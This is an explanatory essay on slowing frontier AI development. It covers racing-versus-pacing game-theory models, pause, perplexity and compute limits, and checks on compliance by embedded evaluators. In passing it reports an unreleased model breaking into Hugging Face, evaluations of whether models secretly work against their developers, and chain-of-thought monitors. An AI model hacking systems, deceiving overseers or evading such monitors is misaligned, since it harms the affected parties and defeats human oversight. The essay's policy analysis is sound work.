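Before any disaster, a firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

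Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are tied race until they reach the safety level, then rise with it at its speed, g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides how much further to go before waiting.

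Suppose the hazard is a constant h per year whenever a firm is above the safety level, and let r = 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5. If both firms start at the safety level and pace along it, their profits grow by 3% a year, and all their future profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3 times their current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow by 6% a year until disaster strikes, and the value is 1/(0.04 + h). Pacing and racing are worth the same when h is 3% a year. Racing is worth 20 times current annual profit if the hazard is 1%, and 11.1 times if it is 5%.

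This compares only what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race. An equilibrium requires that neither firm could do better by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own. To test for this, Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In this example, the lower cutoff is the same 3%. The upper cutoff depends on α but not β, and is 10% if we assume that α is 0.20.

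**Below an annual hazard of 3%,** racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Both firms are better off racing, so they face no dilemma. But a 2% chance of disaster each year adds up to an 18% chance over ten years, and the public would have no say in whether to accept that risk.

**Between 3% and 10%,** racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best by racing too. This is essentially a stag hunt played out over time, and it is where assurance can help most.

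When the hazard is above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing isn't, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1.2% and 4%. A safety breakthrough could therefore make companies more willing to wait for the next one.

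Starting late makes pacing harder. With a hazard of 5%, two evenly matched firms that had already passed the safety level would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.6 years. If it needed longer, they would do better to race, even though they would have been willing to pace if they had started at the safety level. Companies that wait for stronger evidence of danger before slowing down could wait until slowing down is no longer in their interest.

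In the middle range, the threat of a race can also sustain the agreement. Each firm keeps to the slower pace as long as both always have, and if either speeds up, both race forever after. No court or regulator has to punish a firm that cheats, because its rival does so by speeding up. The threat is believable because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

### What changes when models are hidden

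A company's threat to race if its rival does works only if the company can see the rival's progress, and companies keep their most advanced models private for a time. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. In their example, a firm that secretly raced through a one-year lag would gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress. Its rival could then race too, but would never catch up.

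The longest lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. In this example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 4.3 years with a hazard of 5% and about one year with a hazard of 3.5%. Beyond the limit, both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by cheating. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies need a way to see each other's internal models, such as embedded evaluators, more than they need further promises. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, however, firms can sustain pacing with any lag.

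This version of the model assumes that hidden systems create neither profit nor risk until a firm deploys them. That fits recent events badly, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased research system. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, a company that cheats would face the danger sooner, which might make cheating less tempting. The company would also put everyone else at risk before they knew there was anything to respond to.

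### A race between three companies

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period he calls takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The companies compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hoped to gain.

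Delaying progress by a month gives safety research another month, which makes every later stage less dangerous. But it also means living with the current models for another month. Even when delay reduces risk overall, a company still has to decide whether the reduction is worth the wait.

If one rule applied to all three companies and aimed to maximise their joint payoff, a month's delay would be worthwhile once it lowered the total hazard over the takeoff by 0.0025. A racing company would demand a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Part of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Most of it arises because a company that speeds up can take the prize from its rivals, although if they all speed up together, the prize still goes to one of them.

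| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

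The rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6% is far stricter than anything the companies' leaders have proposed. Under it, companies would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on making models more capable, which is close to a pause. In the model, takeoff still ends within six years because computing power doubles every six months. The rule that allows up to a year's delay is closer to what Amodei calls pacing, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

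If only one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down from 50% to just 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is about 27% of the reduction that a rule for everyone would bring. A joint pledge without enforcement would not last, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

In the main version of the model, each company races harder when there are more companies, partly because it has more rivals to take the prize from. This version assumes that the industry's total hazard stays the same as companies join, provided they keep the same research share. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

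Open publication has the opposite effect. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full consequences of the risk its research added for everyone. Gan finds that companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

Releasing an open-weight model some months after building it falls far short of that ideal, because even a short delay gives the publisher a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. Because he treats catastrophe as a failure to control AI, his model does not cover people who would use published findings to do deliberate harm.

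Gan also applied the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, if audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by moving the rest of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4.1%. But Gan fixes the safety share in advance, so he cannot use the model to test whether audits would persuade companies to raise it.

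### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are judgments, not estimates from data. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes his calibration as illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the prize's sensitivity to speed until the model produced that result. His finding that competition for the prize explains most of the race therefore depends on this calibration.

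Gan's results are less dramatic when he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Competition for the prize also matters less. Averaged over the two orders in which he can remove the causes of the race, it accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case.

The calibration fails altogether in some cases, meaning that no value for the prize's sensitivity to speed would make companies settle on the assumed 50%:

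- takeoff lasts less than about 13 months;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would still leave a risk above about 49%;
- more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in existence, as opposed to training new ones.

Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophic risk at 5% to 10%, below the minimum of 11.8% in this version of the model. Those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates are not directly comparable with that minimum. But someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff carries a 10% risk can't use this version.

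These failures do not suggest that companies would slow down voluntarily. If takeoff is short and the prize stays as sensitive to speed as in the main case, the companies race even harder. If the risk is low, they go past 50% even without the prize. The failures cast more doubt on Gan's exact percentages than on his finding that companies race faster than they would choose to as a group.

### Why restraint works in one model and not the other

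The models differ most in whether companies can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch their rivals and can change speed at any time, so a firm that cheats can expect its rival to race. Gan's companies choose their research share once, for the whole takeoff. Nobody can punish a cheat, so nothing makes a pledge last. Gan acknowledges that letting companies change their plans or observe each other's lead could alter his results.

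The rewards also differ. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits for as long as they survive, so they always have future profits to protect. In Gan's model, the reward comes at the end of takeoff and goes to one company. That makes a head start more valuable and leaves no later period in which companies could benefit from having cooperated.

The two models also treat risk differently. In Gan's model, each company adds its own share of the danger, so a company that slows down alone removes some of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable firm. If two firms are level and one slows down, the risk stays the same as long as the other keeps racing. Their optimistic result is therefore about two firms restraining each other, and it does not support the idea that one company can make the race safe by setting an example.

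Both models also assume that companies agree about the danger, but they don't. In the worked example, a company that put the hazard at 5% would want to pace, while one that put it at 2% would think both were better off racing. Promises from the cautious company would not change its rival's mind, but evidence about the hazard might. Two companies that agreed about the hazard might still not trust each other, and they would then need evidence about each other's behaviour.

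How well Fudenberg and Koh's threat would work in practice depends on how quickly a company could notice that a rival had sped up and respond. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the progress in capabilities takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. He places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months. If a company took 3 months to notice that a rival had sped up, the rival might already have finished.

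## How a shared limit on AI progress could be defined

Two companies have to agree on what speeding up means before either can notice that the other has sped up. Any limit has to specify what people will measure, the level it must not pass, the activity that stops at that level, and the condition for starting again.

Anthropic's delay to its next model specifies some of these. The delayed activity is pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model gains its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Smaller-scale research has continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But no measured level triggered the delay, and Anthropic will begin pretraining in January only if it is satisfied with its own progress on security. That standard works for a company restraining itself, but a rival asked to do the same would want to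 know how much security is enough.

Companies also have to choose between limiting how capable models become and limiting how quickly they improve. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than progress at the time (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A limit set at that rate would restrain nobody until AI had made research much faster.

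### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
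2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

During a pause, developers would stop training, stop releasing the model, restrict access to similar models already in use, and withhold related research from publication. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should stop doing the research. They also wanted participants to keep the weights of frontier models private, because nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model.

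The scheme is much vaguer about the level that triggers a pause. Alaga and Schuett call the threshold for failing one of the most important and difficult parts of their proposal, but they don't specify it. It has to be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They also don't specify how alike two models must be to count as similar. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people who agree on that could still disagree about which models have them.

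The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these gaps would matter. It revealed the kind of hacking ability the scheme was meant to catch, so Anthropic and Google would have had to decide whether their own best models were similar to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both would have had a strong commercial reason to conclude that they weren't.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause:

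- Pausing is voluntary, and the only pressure comes from the public.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- Several developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. This might also ease some concerns about competition law, because the auditor could notify the other developers.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

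A legal requirement would make the promise harder to break but no better defined, because the law would still need a pass mark.

Coordinated pausing could catch a dangerous ability that nobody had intended to create, but only if someone tested for it. A company could also comply without slowing down much. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that developers should plan other projects to keep their computers busy during a pause. If those projects trained models just different enough not to count as similar, capability research would continue.

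### A wait before a new model can help build the next

Amodei's speed limit, the wait of 60 to 90 days, would apply only to models significantly more powerful than earlier ones, whether or not anything dangerous had been found. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

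Suppose a company finishes training a new model every 120 days when its latest model helps with research from the first day. During the wait required by the proposed rule, researchers could keep working on the next model with help from older models. The new model could meanwhile work on alignment or security, and the wait itself would not prevent the company from selling it.

The wait therefore slows the company more when the older tools are much worse than the new model. If research without the new model runs at a fraction f of its speed with the model, a wait of w days lengthens the cycle by (1 − f) × w days. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's own 14-day wait and to the range Amodei wants in law.

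| Speed of research without the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of full speed | 120 days | 123 days | 132 days | 138 days |
| 60% of full speed | 120 days | 126 days | 144 days | 156 days |
| 10% of full speed | 120 days | 133 days | 174 days | 201 days |

The middle row is probably close to the largest slowdown that the wait would cause Anthropic today. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Amodei's plan. Without that help, Anthropic would improve its models at 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice, or 60% of its present speed. But it could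 fall back on its previous model, so it would slow down less than that. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

The wait would have a much greater effect if AI took over most of the research. If automation had cut the cycle to 30 days and research without the newest model went at 10% of full speed, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 84 days, and a 90-day wait to 111. The rule would therefore have little effect on today's pace but would make a sudden acceleration much harder, which is close to what Ball says the signatories wanted.

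Real development cycles also overlap. Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Mythos 5.2 48 days after that, on 9 November. If training had finished on those dates, Opus 5.5 would still have been in its waiting period when Mythos 5.2 was finished. Anthropic's researchers would have had to use models at least two months old, but they could have kept working throughout.

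The rule would also stop a leading company from using its best model to pull further ahead. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could not use its new model for capability research for at least two of those months.

To apply the rule, someone would have to decide which models are significantly more powerful. A company could avoid the wait by training a series of small upgrades, each too small to count. It could also use a half-trained model for research, if the waiting period began only when training ended. And it could describe research that makes models more capable as safety work, sometimes fairly. For example, better methods for making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful for research.

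### What OpenAI's perplexity scores measure

In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). His November essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that could be used to set a limit.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

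perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The average of −ln p is 0.92, and exp(0.92) is about 2.5, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

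A perfect model would give every correct token a probability of 1, and its perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible. OpenAI reported *log*-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, which is the number inside the square brackets and can fall as low as 0. Some press accounts, including one by Under30CEO (2026), wrongly gave GPT-4 a perplexity of about 0.91. The table converts OpenAI's figures assuming it used natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

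| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities that OpenAI cannot predict |

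The test text came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company kept out of the training data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The scores therefore measure how well each model predicts that code. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of general ability for older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Stopping at an agreed score

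Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a safety milestone they must reach before going past it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. But his essay has the same gaps as Altman and Brockman's post. He gave no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He also did not specify how to measure the safety milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

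Perplexity is attractive mainly because developers can measure it before they know what a model can do. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities mostly emerge when models get better at prediction. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would restrain dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for. The limit would also work the same way whether people or AI systems had found the improvement.

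If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, OpenAI would reach it before most of its rivals and then have to stop. Microsoft could keep improving its model until it caught up, since its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A fixed limit therefore takes away the leading company's advantage, and that company's agreement matters most. OpenAI deserves credit for proposing one anyway, though it may not expect to stop first.

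Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki admits. One is that companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft could compare itself with OpenAI only because OpenAI gave it access to the test and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

Dividing by the number of tokens can give very different scores to two models that predict a passage equally well. Suppose both have a total loss of 800. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second uses longer tokens and needs only 800, its log-perplexity is 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, the first would look like a recent model and the second like GPT-3.5. Microsoft's Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte, which divides the loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens.

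Perplexity also doesn't measure gains made after pretraining, which is probably its most serious weakness. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its score. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of that progress.

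The remaining two weaknesses make it hard to choose a level. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, so nobody can say which danger begins at 0.70. Text is also partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The difference between a limit of 0.70 and one of 0.68 could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all.

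A model with a better perplexity score is not always more accurate, either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) showed. Suppose one model's first choice is correct 80% of the time. It gives the correct token a probability of 0.7 in those cases and 0.2 in the rest, so its log-perplexity is 0.61. A second model's first choice is correct 90% of the time. It gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 in those cases but only 0.001 in the rest, so its log-perplexity is 0.70. The second model is right more often, but its score is higher, and therefore worse, because it gives the correct token so little probability when it is wrong.

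This matters because companies normally want their scores to be as low as possible, but a company approaching the limit would want its score to stay high. It could use longer tokens or train on data unlike the test text. More simply, it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and move its computing power to reasoning, where further gains would not count.

### Limits on computing power

Governments have already used the amount of computation in a training run as a threshold, so far mainly to decide who must report a run. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Keep the Future Human, a set of policy proposals, would require companies operating in the US to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

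A company can estimate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, so a cap on computation could prevent a dangerous model from being trained. If the limit instead relied on testing finished models, a dangerous model would already exist by the time it failed the test. A cap also does not depend on the choice of test questions or on what the model was trained to do.

But computation is an increasingly poor guide to capability, because better methods let companies get more from the same computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that pretraining becomes several times more efficient each year. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at a fixed cap would achieve as much after two years as a run nine times larger would have at the start. Regulators could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to know how fast efficiency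 was improving, and companies would have a reason to keep that secret.

A cap on single training runs would also miss computing power that companies spend on experiments, on further training or on running a finished model for longer before it answers. A company could meet the cap by moving work into those areas. A broader rule could cover all computing power spent on capability research, as the common rule in Gan's model does, but companies might then relabel some of that research as product development.

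### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Amodei's fifth principle could be implemented as a limit on the computing power used to expand capabilities, or as a rule against training and deploying models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He prefers thresholds and would let an agency set them, according to UA.News. In June he had proposed letting the government block dangerous models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three (InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026)).

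A capability threshold measures what people are worried about, and it counts gains from reasoning that perplexity does not capture. It can also allow harmless progress. For example, a model that got much better at translation but no better at biology would not cross a threshold for biological weapons.

But tests go out of date quickly. Pachocki says that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, meaning models already scored too high on them to show much further improvement. The parties to an agreement would have to keep replacing its tests, and each replacement would reopen the argument about where to set the threshold.

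Combining many tests into one score might make a threshold last longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this to put models on a single scale, but acknowledges that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-5.2 at 152 (range 149 to 157) and Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (range 152 to 158). If developers had agreed to stop at 153, neither company could have been sure whether its model was over the limit.

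Automated AI research is the hardest of Amodei's four areas to measure, because it concerns how fast a whole company works. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that labs track the pace of software progress as an early warning. OpenAI has begun to publish figures about its own staff, and reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run them. That figure shows how much researchers rely on AI but not how much time it saves them, since the same spending could save a month or an afternoon.

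Companies could comply with a capability threshold without slowing down if their tests missed some of what a model can do. A model may fail a task on its own but succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little extra training. A company could also keep several specialised models below the threshold and combine them later.

Requiring a safety case at each threshold, as OpenAI's proposal would in effect do, avoids the need for a single number. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, and a regulator would not have to list every possible danger in advance. Development would resume once the safety case was good enough, so no separate condition for resuming would be needed. But a safety case can still miss a danger that its writers did not think of. A company that writes convincing cases quickly would also not slow down at all, which is acceptable if the cases are sound.

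A company could most easily meet such a requirement without slowing down by treating it as paperwork. In his review of Amodei's plan, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and the same doubt applies to safety cases. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian AI law, alongside its own scaling policy, and he takes the framework to be for the law and the policy to be "for real".

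## How compliance could be checked, and how earlier promises were kept

A limit on AI progress would depend mostly on figures that come from the companies themselves. OpenAI measured its own models' perplexity on its own code, and Anthropic alone will judge whether its security is good enough to start training its next model. A rival that slowed down because of such reports would be trusting a competitor that gains if the reports are wrong.

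Outsiders also see the best models late, because developers use them internally before selling them. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says in its statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Fudenberg and Koh showed that a company that can hide its progress for long enough may gain by breaking an agreement to slow down. Tests of its finished product would reveal the breach only after the company had taken the lead.

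The evidence a checker needs depends on the promise. To check the waiting period Amodei wants, a checker would have to know when training finished, which models the company's researchers have used since, and whether they used them for safety work or capability research. The company's computers could record most of this, but only someone with access to internal logs and staff could check it. To check a limit on perplexity, a checker would have to test the unreleased model on text that its developer had never seen.

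Outside reviewers have already caught problems that a reader of a company's report could easily miss. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case rested substantially on internal tests and monitoring it had not published.

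Four rival developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also gave the same outside evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The exercise covered one month, and METR was looking for misaligned behaviour rather than checking how fast the companies were developing AI. An agreement on pace would need much the same arrangement, but on a permanent basis.

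### What embedded evaluators can see

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei called this access the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

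Anthropic kept much of its promise within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but not about customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

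According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

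These terms apply to evaluators in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic made the announcement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreements' terms are narrower, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes them at length.

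| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access for six people; no veto over publication |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | A narrow review; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | An early-stage arrangement with less access than METR |
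| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
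| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

These evaluators are serious and do useful work, but none of them is assigned the main task Amodei described, checking whether a company keeps its own commitments. thezvi adds that they have no access to OpenAI's staff messages on Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, so it could still meet the pledge.

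Apollo's terms show how a company can control evidence without vetoing a report. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers this autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

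### Trade secrets and the limits of testing

Before they reached these terms, both companies feared leaks of trade secrets and sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report in NDTV. But the same information can be valuable to a rival and necessary for judging a risk. For example, details of a new training method might explain why a model deceives people and also help a competitor copy the model.

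This problem may be easier to solve for promises about pace. A rival could learn that Anthropic waited 60 days before using a model for research without learning how the model was trained. An evaluator could read the company's confidential records and publish only whether it complied. Anthropic does not share its models' architecture with METR, but METR could find out when a training run began without knowing the architecture.

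Checking a schedule is also easier than checking whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less reliable when evaluators test groups of agents instead of single models. Evaluators who misjudge a model's alignment could still correctly establish when its developer started using it.

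Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. A team of six that is also designing its own tests will leave a lot unread. That is manageable if the team only has to verify two or three dates, but six people are far too few to vouch for the safety of the whole company.

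### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them

Anthropic confirmed its agreement with the consulting company Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. These sums are planned investments, not the price of a contract. Accenture described their purpose more broadly, as AI safety, which could include research Anthropic would have paid for anyway.

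Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly for now, although it thinks the funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in a published letter that an independent evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture appears to fail this test, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

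Sacks and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the suspicion that Anthropic is paying for its approval, but personal ties, or donors who have invested in Anthropic, could still influence it. METR's finding against Anthropic's February risk report is better evidence of independence than its funding policy, though a single unfavourable review isn't proof.

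The companies also choose who inspects them. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can switch to another evaluator, so evaluators that want to keep their access are under pressure not to displease it. An agreement between rival companies could reduce that pressure if they had to choose the evaluator together and none could dismiss it alone.

### Where bank examiners and nuclear inspectors got their power

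Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has long kept examiners on site at the largest ones. A bank cannot pick its examiners or send them away, and the law lets them see its books and records. The regulator can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers.

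Banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees. Payment from the company being inspected therefore need not compromise an inspector, as long as the company cannot withhold it. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can stop paying its inspector, Accenture.

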